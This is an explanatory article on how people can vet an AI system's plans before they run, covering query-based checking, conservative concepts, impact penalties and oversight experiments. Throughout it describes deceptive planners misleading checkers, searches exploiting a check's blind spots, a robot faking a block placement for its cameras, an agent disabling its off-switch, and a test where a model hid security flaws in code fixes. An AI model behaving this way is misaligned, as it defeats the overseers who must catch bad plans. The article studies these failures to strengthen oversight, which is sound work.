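# Checking an AI system's plan before it is carried out

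## What does it mean to check an AI system's plan before it is carried out?

Checking a plan means deciding, before anyone acts on it, whether it should go ahead. A building inspector does this by reading the drawings before construction starts. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from causing harm, are interested in checking plans that AI systems draw up, especially ones their users could not have thought of themselves. An inspector knows roughly how buildings stand up, but someone who asks an AI system for a new drug or a redesigned power grid may have no comparable idea of why the proposal should work. They would still like to know, before the first irreversible step, that the plan does what they want and nothing they would object to.

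Suppose a company asks an AI system to move its files from an old server to a new one. The AI system is the *planner*, which searches among possible courses of action and proposes one. The *checker* decides whether the proposal may go ahead. It could be the company's administrator, a program that scans for dangerous commands, or the administrator using that program. The *plan* may be a sequence of actions (copy the files, compare the copies, switch off the old server) or a rule that matches actions to circumstances, such as "if a copy fails, try again, and if it fails twice, stop". The *specification* states what the plan must achieve and what it must avoid. Here it might be an informal sentence, "every file arrives intact and customers never lose access", but for some tasks it can be a formula that a computer evaluates.

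Nobody can observe a plan's consequences before it runs, so the planner and the checker both have to predict them using a *world model*, a description of how the world responds to actions. The company's world model includes, say, the assumption that the new server has enough room. A *side effect* is a consequence outside the task, such as a move that resets every employee's password. A *false pass* is a bad plan that the checker accepts. For example, the administrator might approve the move without noticing that one command erases the only backup. Rejecting good plans is also a mistake. A checker that rejects every plan has no false passes but is useless, so a low rate of false passes is little evidence of a good checker unless we also know how many good plans it accepts.

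AI systems now attempt tasks long enough to make checking their plans first a practical matter. A common measure of this length is the time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human expert if the system is expected to succeed at it half the time. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, keeps a running record called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* uses the data file behind that record and gives the model's horizon as about 17.4 hours. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its tasks, which are mostly well-defined software problems that a program can score. In November it added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).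 Figures for everyday research are lower. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October. Even by METR's more favourable measure, a system fails about half the time on tasks at its horizon, and an expert who looked for the failures by redoing the work would need two long days for each task.

### The problem in three parts

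Yudkowsky (2016), in *Safe plan identification and verification*, gave the problem a compact statement. Eliezer Yudkowsky is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the theory of safe AI, and he had in mind a "Task AGI": an artificial general intelligence that carries out bounded tasks for its users and has no long-term programme of its own. He asks how to give such a system examples, answers and instructions so that three things hold:

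- (a) the system can identify outcomes in which it has fulfilled the task;
- (b) it can find an acceptable plan that reaches one of those outcomes without bad side effects;
- (c) the user can verify, by asking further questions, that the plan really is acceptable.

Part (a) can fail even when every example is correct. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes a set of pictures in which the camouflaged tanks all happen to be in sunshine and the empty forests under cloud. The pictures fit the concepts "tank" and "sunny day" equally well, and they also fit "brighter pixels", which is simpler than either. Yudkowsky proposes that the system notice when several concepts fit and ask the user which one they meant. Part (b) can fail even when (a) succeeds, because the system may understand the task but find only objectionable ways to do it.

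Part (c) differs from (a) and (b) because it does not improve the plan itself. A system could satisfy (a) and (b) completely and produce an excellent plan, yet leave its users unable to tell it from a disastrous one. If a checker never passed a bad plan, failures of (a) and (b) would only cause delay, because the checker would reject bad plans until a good one arrived or the users gave up. This is why it is tempting to rely mostly on (c), and why its reliability matters so much.

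Communicating the task is only part of this problem. In doing so, the user gives the system information about which outcomes count as success. For verification, the system must give the user information about both what its plan would achieve and how. The system also needs some knowledge of the user's values along with the task, although Yudkowsky asks not for a full account of them but for a rough idea of what kind of world the user would find acceptable after the task.

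Yudkowsky also distinguishes this problem from corrigibility, the property of a system that lets its operators stop or change it. The two differ mainly in timing, because a check happens before the plan starts, while operators need correction once a plan is running and has gone wrong. A planner could submit every plan for approval and still resist a shutdown halfway through. The problems overlap because a checker can require the plan to include a way to stop it. He points out that if someone presses the abort button while the planner is halfway through building tiny self-copying machines, the machines have to switch off too, since they would otherwise keep running after the planner stopped.

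### Four faults in one simple order

His test case is the order to paint all cars pink. The order is silly, which makes it a useful example because it is clear what a person who gave it would want.

A system told to paint cars pink may carry out the wrong task. It could paint everything pink to be sure of covering anything that might count as a car. It could use white paint, which is cheaper, and light the cars in pink. Or it could finish the cars and go on to fill the reachable universe with small pink ones. If the users taught it the goal by holding a picture of a pink car in front of a webcam, it might be pursuing pink pixels in the camera's feed rather than pink cars. A checker who compares the plan with the written order will miss some of these errors, because a white car under pink light does look pink. The checker has to compare the plan with what the users meant.

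A plan can also complete the task but cause harm along the way. A machine told to paint cars pink might use poisonous paint because it costs less, or drive over people who stand between it and a car. The checker has to think of consequences that the specification doesn't mention, and no list of those is ever complete. One response is to have the system avoid large changes of any kind ("low-impact" planning). Yudkowsky warns that this can also produce strange plans, such as subtly changing people's brains so that nobody notices the new colour.

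His list has no clear case of a wrong prediction about the world, but suppose the planner picks a paint that is listed in its data as harmless and durable, and the data on durability are wrong. After one winter the paint flakes off into the rivers. Leaving a painted panel in salt water for a few months would have helped to catch the error. Reading the plan more carefully would not have, because the plan would be a good one if the planner's model of the world were correct.

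The last fault is a step whose purpose is hidden. One outcome Yudkowsky wants to rule out is that the system builds another AI, which paints the cars and then goes on to cover everything else with pink cars. In a written plan, this might appear as "start a helper program to coordinate the painting crews". Until the last car is painted, every consequence is exactly as promised. To catch this fault, the checker has to find out why the step is there and what it leaves behind after the task.

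Paul Christiano, another researcher on AI alignment, doubts in his comments on Yudkowsky's list that each of these faults needs its own technical remedy. He would have people judge the individual steps and reject plans with huge side effects, and have the system learn from their judgements to avoid such plans. People would weigh how well a step serves the painting along with other considerations. Christiano distinguishes two kinds of specification. One is a concept that people hope the system will extend to new cases as they intended, and he is pessimistic about that. The other is the verdict of a process that people can actually run, given enough time, in which case the system only has to predict the verdict.

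This would greatly simplify the planner's side of the problem. But the judges would then have to be right about plans they did not invent, and Christiano grants that building a good enough evaluator would mean solving several big research problems, though he is optimistic about them. Both men need a checker that can recognise a bad plan, so they disagree mostly about how to build the planner.

### Where bad plans come from

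The same fault can reach the checker in different ways, and a fix for one may not help with another. The poisonous paint described earlier is an example.

An honest planner can make mistakes, but it reports what it expects its plan to do. For example, it might propose painting cars with a harmful paint because its data list the paint as safe. If asked, it would say that it expects nobody to fall ill, which gives the checker an assumption to test. A second planner with different data might also catch the mistake, and so might a trial on one car.

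Suppose an AI system is asked to plan the production of a cheap paint. It drafts thousands of plans and submits the cheapest one that passes a checker, which compares the ingredients with a list of known poisons. The checker rejects most poisonous paints, but a cheap one can pass if its poison is missing from the list. The search favours whatever the check overlooks, even though nothing in the process aims to mislead anyone. An error that is rare for a single draft becomes likely over many drafts. If a checker wrongly accepts one bad draft in a hundred, and the drafts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 bad drafts passes is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

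Christiano describes a small real example he heard from the roboticist Chelsea Finn. A robot was supposed to put a block into a slot. Instead, it placed the block far from the slot, in a position where the cameras showed it as if it were inside. As he recalls it, the researchers solved the problem by adding data on the positions of the robot's joints, so a placement that only looked right on camera no longer passed the check. Christiano says the case does not show the full difficulty, and it was indeed an easy one because the researchers could see where the block was.

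A deceptive planner chooses its plan or its explanation to mislead the checker. For example, it has information that the paint is poisonous but describes it as a standard industrial coating. Asking more questions may only produce more misleading answers, unless the checker can compare them with something the planner doesn't control. A good record is also weaker evidence that the next plan is sound, because a deceptive planner could submit a hundred sound plans and save the bad one for when it matters.

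Training can make it hard to distinguish a search that exploits the check from a planner that deceives. Yudkowsky imagines one user who waves strawberries and other objects in front of a webcam while a second user presses a button to mark the strawberries. "Strawberries" and "events that make the user press the button" fit the training cases equally well. A system that learned the second goal might study the person at the button and look for ways to get a press without strawberries. In practice, the checker sees the same plan in every case and has to choose its tests without knowing which kind of planner produced it.

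### What plan checking adds to other grounds for trust

Someone might trust an AI system with a high-stakes task for other reasons. They might understand its cognition well enough to know which considerations went into the plan, and so be confident of a good result without being able to predict the details. Or they might rely on its record on many similar tasks. But researchers train today's systems rather than designing their reasoning piece by piece, so they have little understanding of how a system arrived at a particular plan. A record is weak evidence for a task unlike any before it, and a sufficiently capable system might be able to tell a trial run from the real task.

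If the check on a plan is good enough, the motives of the AI system that wrote it stop mattering, much as a sound bridge design is sound whoever drew it.

Checking a plan is less useful in two situations. First, the plan may be too opaque to evaluate. For example, a laboratory might be asked to assemble a long strand of DNA when no reader can work out what the strand will produce. Second, the plan may depend on decisions that have not been made yet, as when the planner proposes to build a laboratory, run some experiments and use the results to decide what to do next. The checker cannot review those later decisions, so approving the whole plan means trusting the planner's future judgement, which again requires insight into its cognition or a record of similar work. The checker can instead approve the plan only up to the next decision and require a new proposal there, but this causes a delay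 each time.

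## How could a user vet a plan by asking questions about it?

The obvious way to vet a plan is to ask the planner to explain it, and then ask about anything that seems doubtful. Yudkowsky sketches such a system in a comment on *Task-directed AGI*, an article on Arbital, a website about AI alignment. People give the system a short-term objective, it describes its plan and the probable consequences, and it acts only after they have checked both. They then look at the results before giving it another task.

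### The procedure step by step

Suppose a company wants to move its files to a new server. The planner first lists its commands and what it expects from each. For example, it might expect that copying the customer records will take six hours and that the website will be slow during that time.

A long plan may contain thousands of such lines, so the planner next flags those that need attention. Yudkowsky suggests flagging large effects of any kind, steps that differ from ones people have approved before, and any new technology or resources the task would need. For example, a system that has only seen people cook burritos should ask before making one with nanotechnology.

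The planner may also be unsure what the user meant, in which case it matters which questions it asks. Suppose a system has learned "bright picture" instead of "tank" from pictures of tanks on sunny days. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* describes how the system might try to sharpen this concept by showing the user patterns of middling brightness. The user sees no tanks and truthfully rejects them all, so the system concludes that only very bright pictures count. Asking about a picture of a tank on a cloudy day would have exposed the mistake.

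The user can now approve the plan, ask more questions or veto it. A veto is more useful to the planner if it comes with a reason. If the administrator just says no, the planner can't tell whether the problem was the slow website or the command that deletes the old backup. With a reason, the planner can revise the plan, but the administrator then has to check the whole plan again, because fixing one step may cause a problem in another. For example, keeping the old backup might fill up the new server.

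A checklist called *user querying* lists ways that vetting a plan through questions can go wrong. The planner may fail to flag something bad, or the user may wrongly think a flagged item is harmless. The planner may also be unable to explain a flag, much as a Go professional may be unable to explain to an amateur why a move is bad. The user's approval is then blind trust, and the planner might as well drop the step without asking. The checklist also includes the risk that a planner might seek out bad steps that the user won't recognise as bad. This risk exists whenever approval decides which plans go ahead.

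### How well the planner knows its user

A planner that knew its user better could skip many of these questions. Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* sorts planners by how much they know, with a request to cure a patient's cancer as the example.

At the lowest level, the planner understands the task but nothing else about people. It may propose a treatment that removes the cancer and kills the patient, because it has no information that anyone would mind. The user has to vet every potential impact separately, so this level saves no questions, but people are unlikely to trust such a planner too much.

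"Do What You Don't Know I Dislike" is one level up. The planner has a general notion of human health and treats it as something people care about, so it seals off any blood vessels it cuts without being told. The user can skip questions with obvious answers and reach an acceptable plan in fewer rounds. The new risk is a gap in the planner's list of things people care about. If the list covers survival and pain but not fertility, the planner may not flag a treatment that makes the patient infertile, and a user who has seen it handle everything else sensibly has less reason to ask about it.

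The next level, "Do What You Know I Understood", is the most useful one for checking plans. The planner models what its users believe and reports where its own forecast differs from their expectations. Suppose a doctor approves a drug, expecting it to cause a month of nausea. The planner predicts the nausea too, but also predicts permanent deafness in one patient in five, and lists this as item 312 of 400. The doctor could read the whole list and still miss it. A planner on this level would put the deafness at the top. It wouldn't need to flag the nausea, because the doctor already expects it. It should also report disappointments, for example if the doctor expects the patient to be home in a week and the planner predicts two months.

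The planner only has to recognize that the doctor hasn't considered that a cure could cause deafness, and the doctor can then decide whether that is acceptable. This helps with a basic weakness of vetting a plan by asking questions, which is that people don't ask about dangers that haven't occurred to them. They also don't have to read about consequences they already expected. But any detailed forecast differs from a person's in many trivial ways, so the planner still needs the previous level's sense of what matters to choose which differences to report.

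Comparing forecasts can't reveal a mistake that both sides share. If neither the doctor nor the planner expects the drug to react with the patient's other medicine, there is no difference to report. The planner may also be wrong about what the doctor believes. If it underestimates what the doctor knows, it wastes a little of their time, but if it wrongly assumes they know about the deafness, it won't mention it. It should therefore lean towards telling people things they may already know. A deceptive planner is a worse problem, because a list of what the doctor doesn't expect also shows what the doctor might fail to notice. Even an honest-looking report is useful only if it matches what the planner really expects, and checking that is a separate problem.

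From here on, the planner takes over more of the user's judgement. In "Do What I Know I Mean", it has a model that predicts human preferences, which it might build by reading a large amount of online writing. It can guess that the user wants the cancer gone so that the patient will be healthier, so fewer questions are needed about purpose and about trade-offs, such as whether a few extra months are worth a much harsher treatment. Arbital warns that such a model is complicated, hard to train and more likely to break if it produces the plans itself than if it only flags problems in plans from a simpler process. Accurate models of people also make deception easier if something else goes wrong, and a detailed enough model of a mind might itself be a mind that can suffer.

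A planner at the "Do What I Don't Know I Mean" level goes further and tries to notice when extra knowledge might change the user's mind. It might see that a surgeon who asks for a radical operation hasn't read about a milder treatment that works as well. Arbital advises that the planner warn the user rather than act on its guess, so this level can add questions. It also exposes people to arguments that a very capable system has picked because they change minds, and some of those arguments might persuade for reasons other than being correct.

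At the top level, the planner does what it thinks the user, or everyone, would ask for if they were as smart as the planner ("extrapolated volition"). It doesn't need answers from the user as they are now. If the user objects, the planner can decide that they object only because they don't know enough. The objection therefore doesn't bind the planner unless the design includes a veto that doesn't depend on the planner's theory of what the user would want.

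### Which questions are worth asking

Even a well-informed planner will have more questions than its user has time to answer. A simple rule is to ask when the probability that the user would object, multiplied by the loss if the planner went ahead despite that objection, exceeds the burden of asking.

Suppose the planner estimates a 2% chance that the administrator would object to deleting the old backup, and a wrong deletion would cost the company $50,000. The expected loss is 0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000. If reading and answering a question takes $20 worth of the administrator's time, the planner should ask. Suppose it also estimates a 30% chance that the administrator would dislike the new folder names, which would cost $40 to change later. The expected loss is $12, which is less than $20, so the planner shouldn't ask about the names, even though an objection to them is fifteen times as likely.

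This assumes that the administrator would give the right answer. If they would recognise a bad deletion only half the time, asking saves $500 on average, still far more than the $20 it costs. If they would recognise only one in a hundred, asking saves $10 on average and isn't worth the $20. The planner should then drop the step or find someone better to ask.

The rule's weak point is that the planner estimates the probability itself. If it wrongly puts the chance of an objection at 0.01%, the expected loss falls to $5 and the planner deletes the backup without asking. The rule therefore helps only when the planner has doubts. Setting a minimum probability, say 1%, for any step that nobody can undo would partly fix this. It would also produce more questions, and *user querying* raises the possibility that there are already too many, because a user might have time for only the top 1,000 flagged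 items, and one time in ten something bad might be further down the list.

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, build the same trade-off into a mathematical model. In it, a fixed pretrained system proposes an action at each step. The AI chooses whether to *play* (act on its own) or *ask*, and the human simultaneously chooses whether to *trust* or *oversee*. The human can replace the action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and the human oversees. Otherwise the action goes ahead, even if the human chose to oversee.

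Their main theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the game is a "Markov potential game", in which one shared quantity Φ tracks what either player gains by changing their own behaviour. The two players' values are then

V_AI = Φ + U_AI and V_H = Φ + U_H,

where U_AI depends only on the human's behaviour and U_H only on the AI's. The second is that U_H doesn't fall when the AI switches from asking to playing, which rules out a human who benefits from the questions themselves. Now suppose the AI makes this switch at one point and gains by it. The switch can't affect U_AI, so Φ must have risen. U_H hasn't fallen, so the human can't be worse off.

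The proof is short because the assumptions are strong. The simplest way to satisfy them is to give both players the same reward, so that what helps one doesn't hurt the other. If the rewards differ by small private amounts, up to κ per step, the human may lose as much as 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the next step relative to the present one. Even with κ = 0.01, that is 4 when γ = 0.99.

Overman and Bayati also consider a shared reward that penalises unsafe actions as well as asking and overseeing. They prove that, if a safe arrangement exists, the one with the smallest penalty for asking and overseeing is stable, meaning that neither player can reduce that penalty alone without giving up safety. But someone has to specify which actions are unsafe, and this may be the hardest part for a plan that no person could have devised.

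The first test of the model used a small grid, where lava blocked a route the system had learned before the lava was added. Stepping into lava carried a penalty of 50, and asking and overseeing carried penalties of 0.1 each. If oversight always removes the danger, and ignoring any loss from a detour, consultation is worthwhile when the chance of lava exceeds 0.2/50, or 0.4%. After training, the players never stepped into lava and intervened on 28.2% of steps, down from about half. The overseer only had to recognise lava, and picked a safe move at random.

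A second test used office-like tasks with missing details, such as an instruction to place a first trade on the Binance exchange that didn't say what to buy or how much. The AI learned to ask at 99.4% of risky points and 3.9% of safe ones. Language models played both the AI and the "human", and the test was designed so that the next step was always safe if the AI asked and the "human" oversaw. The result is evidence that two models can learn when to consult each other, but the test didn't show whether a person would spot the problem once consulted.

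### The danger of a planner that is almost always right

As a planner improves, its user finds fewer faults and has less reason to keep looking. Arbital calls the result the "Valley of Dangerous Complacency", where the planner is almost always right but occasionally very wrong, and the user is no longer alert to its errors. It contrasts a reliability of 99% with one of 99.999999%. At 1,000 plans a year, that is the difference between ten bad plans a year and one every 100,000 years.

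A user can't easily tell a planner that is right 99% of the time from one that is right 99.999999% of the time. The first has a 37% chance of producing 100 good plans in a row. To show the higher rate with 95% confidence, a user would need about 300 million plans without a fault, which would take 300,000 years at 1,000 plans a year. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) proposes a measure of the gap between what a user asked for and what the AI did, and notes that no agreed measure exists.

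A better planner can leave its user worse off if the user checks its plans less carefully. Suppose that 50 of a planner's 1,000 plans are bad and a wary user catches nine in ten of them, so five get through. If the company then buys a planner with only ten bad plans in 1,000 and the user stops checking, all ten get through. Whether people relax this much is an empirical question, but even if they keep checking, more bad plans get through than before if they catch fewer than half of the new planner's bad plans.

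### Predicting the user's answer instead of asking

Christiano would replace most consultations with predictions. In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, he describes a system that, whenever it needs a human's judgement, has a small probability, say 0.001%, of consulting a person. Otherwise it predicts what the person would have said and acts on that. At 1,000 decisions a year, this means about one consultation a century, but a warehouse with a million decisions a day would need about ten a day, and its overseer could spend an hour on each. Christiano wouldn't reduce the probability to zero, because overseers need practice and the system needs examples of their judgement.

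He argues that real consultation becomes impractical because people can't take part in every important decision, and the effort multiplies if they need advice from other AI systems that also have to consult people. He also doubts that a planner could follow an instruction like "do no harm" without predicting what its user would call harm, so it would need good predictions anyway.

He claims that if a system works safely when it really consults people, and most of those consultations are replaced with predictions, the new system will fail catastrophically only if it makes an inaccurate prediction or if the original would have failed too. Yudkowsky (2015) accepts this with some conditions. One is that people would answer the hundredth question the same way even if the system had only simulated asking them the first 99. But he expects most systems that anyone would want to build to mispredict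 people at the most critical moments. He thinks it is much easier to build a planner that avoids needless effects and reports the large ones than a planner whose predictions are so good that nobody needs to check them.

Christiano replies that most wrong predictions would be harmless. A system needs only the vaguest understanding of people to predict that its user wouldn't give an order that would kill them. In Arbital's *Act based agents* he compares good behaviour to a massive crater around the right interpretation of what people want. A system that lands anywhere inside it will do things like ask the user and avoid manipulating them, and people can correct the remaining errors over time. He therefore goes further and claims that, if people behave sensibly, a catastrophe would require an obviously and badly wrong prediction. He sets aside one exception, a system that believes it is in a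 simulation where something hostile is about to replace the human.

Yudkowsky answers that a prediction can be obviously wrong to a person and still be reasonable given the data. He imagines ten barrels that the human can look into and the AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and the human says "red" each time. The AI predicts "red" for the tenth, which contains white balls. This objection is important for vetting plans because the plans that most need a check are the ones least like those the user has already judged.

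He also worries about small errors that add up. Suppose a person would make some vital remark at least once in 100 rounds of instructions. They probably won't make it in any given round, so a system that always predicts the most likely response leaves it out of all 100. Guessing at random, with a 1% chance of the remark in each round, still leaves it out of 37% of runs. A similar example appears in *predicting hch using expert advice*, where a person's answers to two questions always add up to 1. A system that predicts each answer separately gets a total of 0 or 2 half the time. A system could instead predict the whole series of answers together. If the remark hasn't been made by the hundredth round, the system should be nearly certain that it is due. Yudkowsky expects this reply, but doubts that a system with patchy knowledge of people would manage it, and points out that there may be no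 final round.

By the end, the two largely agree that a safe system that consults people could be turned into one that rarely does, if its predictions are accurate. Yudkowsky insists that the predictions must actually be correct, not just reasonable given past data. Christiano suggests a test in which people think at length about recorded decisions and researchers compare their verdicts with the AI's predictions. This could find common errors, but finding rare ones would take far more consultations than he has in mind. Suppose a system makes ten million decisions a year, consults people on 100 of them and mispredicts one decision in 10,000. It makes about 1,000 wrong predictions a year, and the chance that the 100 consultations include any of them is about 1%. If all 1,000 are mild, as Christiano expects, people can repair the damage afterwards. If one is severe, like the tenth barrel, they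 would probably learn of it only from the result.

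## Can a system be made to propose plans that are easier to vet?

A user's questions have to catch whatever bad plans the planner produces, so it would help if the planner produced fewer. In the search for a cheap paint, a checker that wrongly accepts one bad draft in a hundred has a 95% chance of accepting at least one of 300 bad drafts. With only ten bad drafts, the chance falls to about 10%, assuming those ten are no harder to catch than the others. A restriction that rules out the obviously poisonous paints but leaves the subtly poisonous ones helps much less.

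Researchers have proposed restricting planners to familiar methods, small changes, less thorough searches, or plans that people can stop halfway. Each restriction also rules out some good plans.

### Staying close to what people have approved

A learning system tends to pick the simplest rule that fits its examples, and this rule may cover far more than the examples do. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* illustrates this with an unstated category of numbers that includes 3, 5, 13 and 19 but not 4, 14 or 28. "All odd numbers" fits, but it also includes −1 and 9^999. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" fits too and includes only nine numbers, and "primes from 3 to 19" includes seven. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is narrower still, but it just lists the examples and could never include a new case. A *conservative* concept is simple but has as few members as possible.

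Suppose a user shows a planner five burritos and five other objects, and asks for a sixth burrito. Under the simplest rule that separates the two groups, a burrito containing botulinum toxin may still count as a burrito, because none of the rejected objects contained the toxin. The user could add a poisoned burrito to the rejected examples, but the planner might then use ricin, and after that radioactive iodine. A conservative planner depends less on such a list, because the five good burritos contained no poison of any kind. Its rule has to be about the burritos themselves, not pictures of them, since a poisoned burrito can look the same as a safe one.

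Conservative planning applies this idea to methods as well as results. The planner favors buying ingredients and cooking them, because that is how people made the burritos in its examples. If an unfamiliar method looks much better, the planner can propose it and flag that step for the user. The user then reviews a mostly familiar plan with one or two unfamiliar steps, which is easier than reviewing an entirely unfamiliar one.

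The weakness of this approach is that a plan can count as similar to the user's examples and still be dangerous. Arbital warns that even a narrow concept may include some dangerous cases, and that a powerful search could find them. For example, red kidney beans are safe after boiling but can be poisonous if the cook only warms them, and a burrito with warmed beans contains only ingredients from the user's examples. In the server move, the administrator has often approved copying files and deleting old backups, so a plan that deletes the backup before making the copy uses familiar steps in an unfamiliar order.

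Christiano suggests that the planner should instead consider many possible meanings of "burrito" and make whatever is most likely to be one. In their exchange on Arbital, Yudkowsky doubts that the two approaches are equivalent. If the user's good examples were fresh burritos and the bad ones stale, the object most likely to count as a burrito might be extremely fresh in a way that no real burrito is.

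Christiano also points out that a conservative system is at a significant disadvantage compared with one that isn't. The disadvantage is small for making burritos but large for designing a new drug, because a plan that people couldn't have devised is unlikely to resemble plans they have already approved.

### Penalising change

A planner could also use unfamiliar methods as long as it changes little. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, looked for a general definition of "low impact", so that a powerful system wouldn't change the world extensively even if its goal was dangerous. The usual form of such a proposal subtracts a penalty from the score of each plan π:

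score(π) = U(π) − λ · E[d(o_π, o_0)]

Here U(π) is how well the plan does the task, o_π is its outcome, and o_0 is the outcome if the planner does nothing. The function d measures the distance between the two outcomes, E averages over what might happen, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The hope is that "a big change" is much simpler to define than "a bad change", so that nobody has to list everything people care about.

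The difficulty is in choosing d. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose a measure called *attainable utility preservation*. It treats an action as a big change if it greatly alters how well the system could pursue other goals. Breaking a vase, for example, interferes with every goal that involves the vase. The penalty for action a in situation s is

Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|,

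where Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the system could expect on auxiliary goal i after taking the action, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The system divides this sum by the total of the Q_i(s, ∅), multiplies by λ and subtracts the result from its reward for the task.

Suppose a factory robot can gain an extra 0.1 of reward by taking a shortcut that wrecks a machine. It has three auxiliary goals, worth 10, 8 and 2 if it does nothing, and wrecking the machine lowers the second from 8 to 3. The penalty is 5 out of a total of 20, or 0.25. Multiplying this by λ = 0.67, the default in the tests by Turner and colleagues, gives a deduction of about 0.17, which is more than the 0.1 gained, so the robot goes round the machine.

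The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what the designers want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random for small grid worlds, where the possible side effects included irreversibly pushing a crate into a corner and bumping into a person. As few as five random goals produced careful behaviour. The measure penalises gains in ability as well as losses, because a robot that hides from someone coming to switch it off keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost.

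A penalty like this can fail if "doing nothing" is defined badly. In another grid, a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt. If the penalty compares the world with one in which the robot never acted, the intact vase counts as a change, so the robot may collect its reward and then throw the vase away to avoid the penalty. Turner and colleagues therefore compare acting with not acting at each step, so that leaving the vase alone once it is safe incurs no penalty.

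But a comparison over a single step can miss slow effects. Suppose a robot has two steps to disable its off-switch. If it does nothing on the first step, it can still disable the switch on the second, so disabling it immediately looks almost the same as doing nothing. The penalty for disabling the switch is 1 at the weight on future reward used in the tests, whereas a comparison with being switched off would give 250. Predicting several steps ahead would help, but it requires a good world model, and a version of the system that learned without one failed the off-switch test.

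More capable planners would have stranger options. Arbital's *Low impact* considers a system that has to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. It might kill enough people to keep annual deaths at the level they would have reached without the cure, cancelling the cure's benefit. It might also spread across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies as it would have been. Both plans would bring the world closer to one in which the system did nothing.

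Exempting the consequences of completing the task from the penalty would remove the system's reason to cancel the benefits, but it would also exempt consequences that people object to. If the system painted a car with self-copying machines, for example, the machines' spread would be exempt because it follows from the painting. Exempting only the consequences people welcome, such as healthy patients, would take the knowledge of human values that the penalty was supposed to replace.

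The penalty can also stop affecting which plan the system chooses. Any action eventually changes the weather everywhere, so if the measure counts every displaced air molecule, all plans may get the same maximum penalty and the system behaves as if there were none. Two planners that back each other up can have the opposite problem. If either did nothing, the other would do the whole job, so each one's contribution can count as changing almost nothing.

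An impact measure could help the checker even if it would be unsafe for the system to minimise it. Arbital suggests using one to sort a plan's effects by size and show the largest to the user. For a cancer cure, the list might start with the fall in deaths, which the user would approve, followed by any other effects of similar size. The measure then only has to catch the large effects, and the user decides which of them are bad.

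A high λ can stop the system from working altogether, while a low one allows side effects again. In the grids, reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the robot could pursue none of its auxiliary goals. Finishing therefore incurred the largest possible penalty and earned a net reward of 1 − λ, so the robot never finished when λ was above 1. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the system does something useful, but a task like curing cancer scores badly at any cautious setting because its purpose is to make a large change.

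### Letting weaker models set the penalty

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust λ automatically and replace the auxiliary goals with scores from other AI models. The main system proposes several actions and gives each a utility score U. One option is a *baseline*, a cautious choice that people assume to be harmless. Weaker models, the overseers, then score every option, and an option's penalty Δ is the sum of the differences between its scores and the baseline's. The system takes the option with the highest U − λΔ, observes whether it did harm, and updates λ:

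new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

where ℓ is 1 after a harmful action and 0 after a harmless one, α is the rate of harm that the user will tolerate, and η is the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 harmless actions to undo the effect of one harmful one, so λ stays level when one action in 20 does harm, which is the 5% that the user chose.

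Their theorem limits the average harm over n actions to

α + ((λ̄ − λ_0)/η + 1)/n,

where λ_0 is the starting value and λ̄ is a value high enough that the system always takes the baseline. If (λ̄ − λ_0)/η is 10, the extra term is 3.7 percentage points after 300 actions and 0.04 after 30,000. The bound holds even if an adversary picks the situations. It requires that the baseline never does harm, that the overseers together never score another option exactly like the baseline, and that someone finds out after each action whether it did harm.

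Overman and Bayati tested the method on the 300 software problems of SWE-bench Lite. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a thorough fix, a medium one, and a minimal one that served as the baseline. Half the time, on average, it had instructions to hide a security flaw in the thorough fix. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each fix, and each copy saw it alongside four random files from the project.

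| Setting | Fixes with a hidden flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal fix | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the thorough fix | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of flaws stayed near or below the target. When the chance of sabotage jumped from 20% to 80% partway through, the rate stayed within about two percentage points of the target, while the rate under a method based on majority votes rose well above it.

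But these rates aren't evidence that the overseers could spot the flaws. λ rises after every failure until the system falls back on the minimal fix, and most of the safety in this test came from that fallback. Using the thorough fix on a random 9.1% of problems and the minimal fix on the rest, with no overseers, would on average leave a flaw in 5% of the fixes and solve about 13.5% of the problems. With the overseers, the system solved 14.3%, which is two or three more problems out of 300. At the 25% target, the same calculation gives 18.5%, compared with the reported 19.7%.

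The results were better in a text adventure from the MACHIAVELLI collection, in which players can lie, steal and betray for advantage. Without oversight, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a violation rate of 21.5% and an average reward of 54.0. A target of 15% reduced the rate to 12.7% with no measurable loss of reward, which averaged 55.5. A target of 5% reduced the rate to 6.2%, but the reward fell to 39.5. Other calls to Sonnet counted the violations, so these figures omit any it failed to recognise.

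The method controls a long-run rate and learns from harm that has already happened. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. A company can tolerate flaws in one patch out of 20 if it finds and repairs them, but a 5% target doesn't help in vetting a single plan to redesign a power grid.

### Searching less hard

A planner with an impact penalty still searches for the highest score, and it may reach that score through a gap in the definition of impact. (A later section explains why this kind of search is so dangerous for a checker.) Yudkowsky would like a planner that paints the car, keeps its side effects reasonably small and then stops trying to do better. Accepting any plan that scores above a threshold isn't enough, because a plan to build another AI that maximises the score would also pass.

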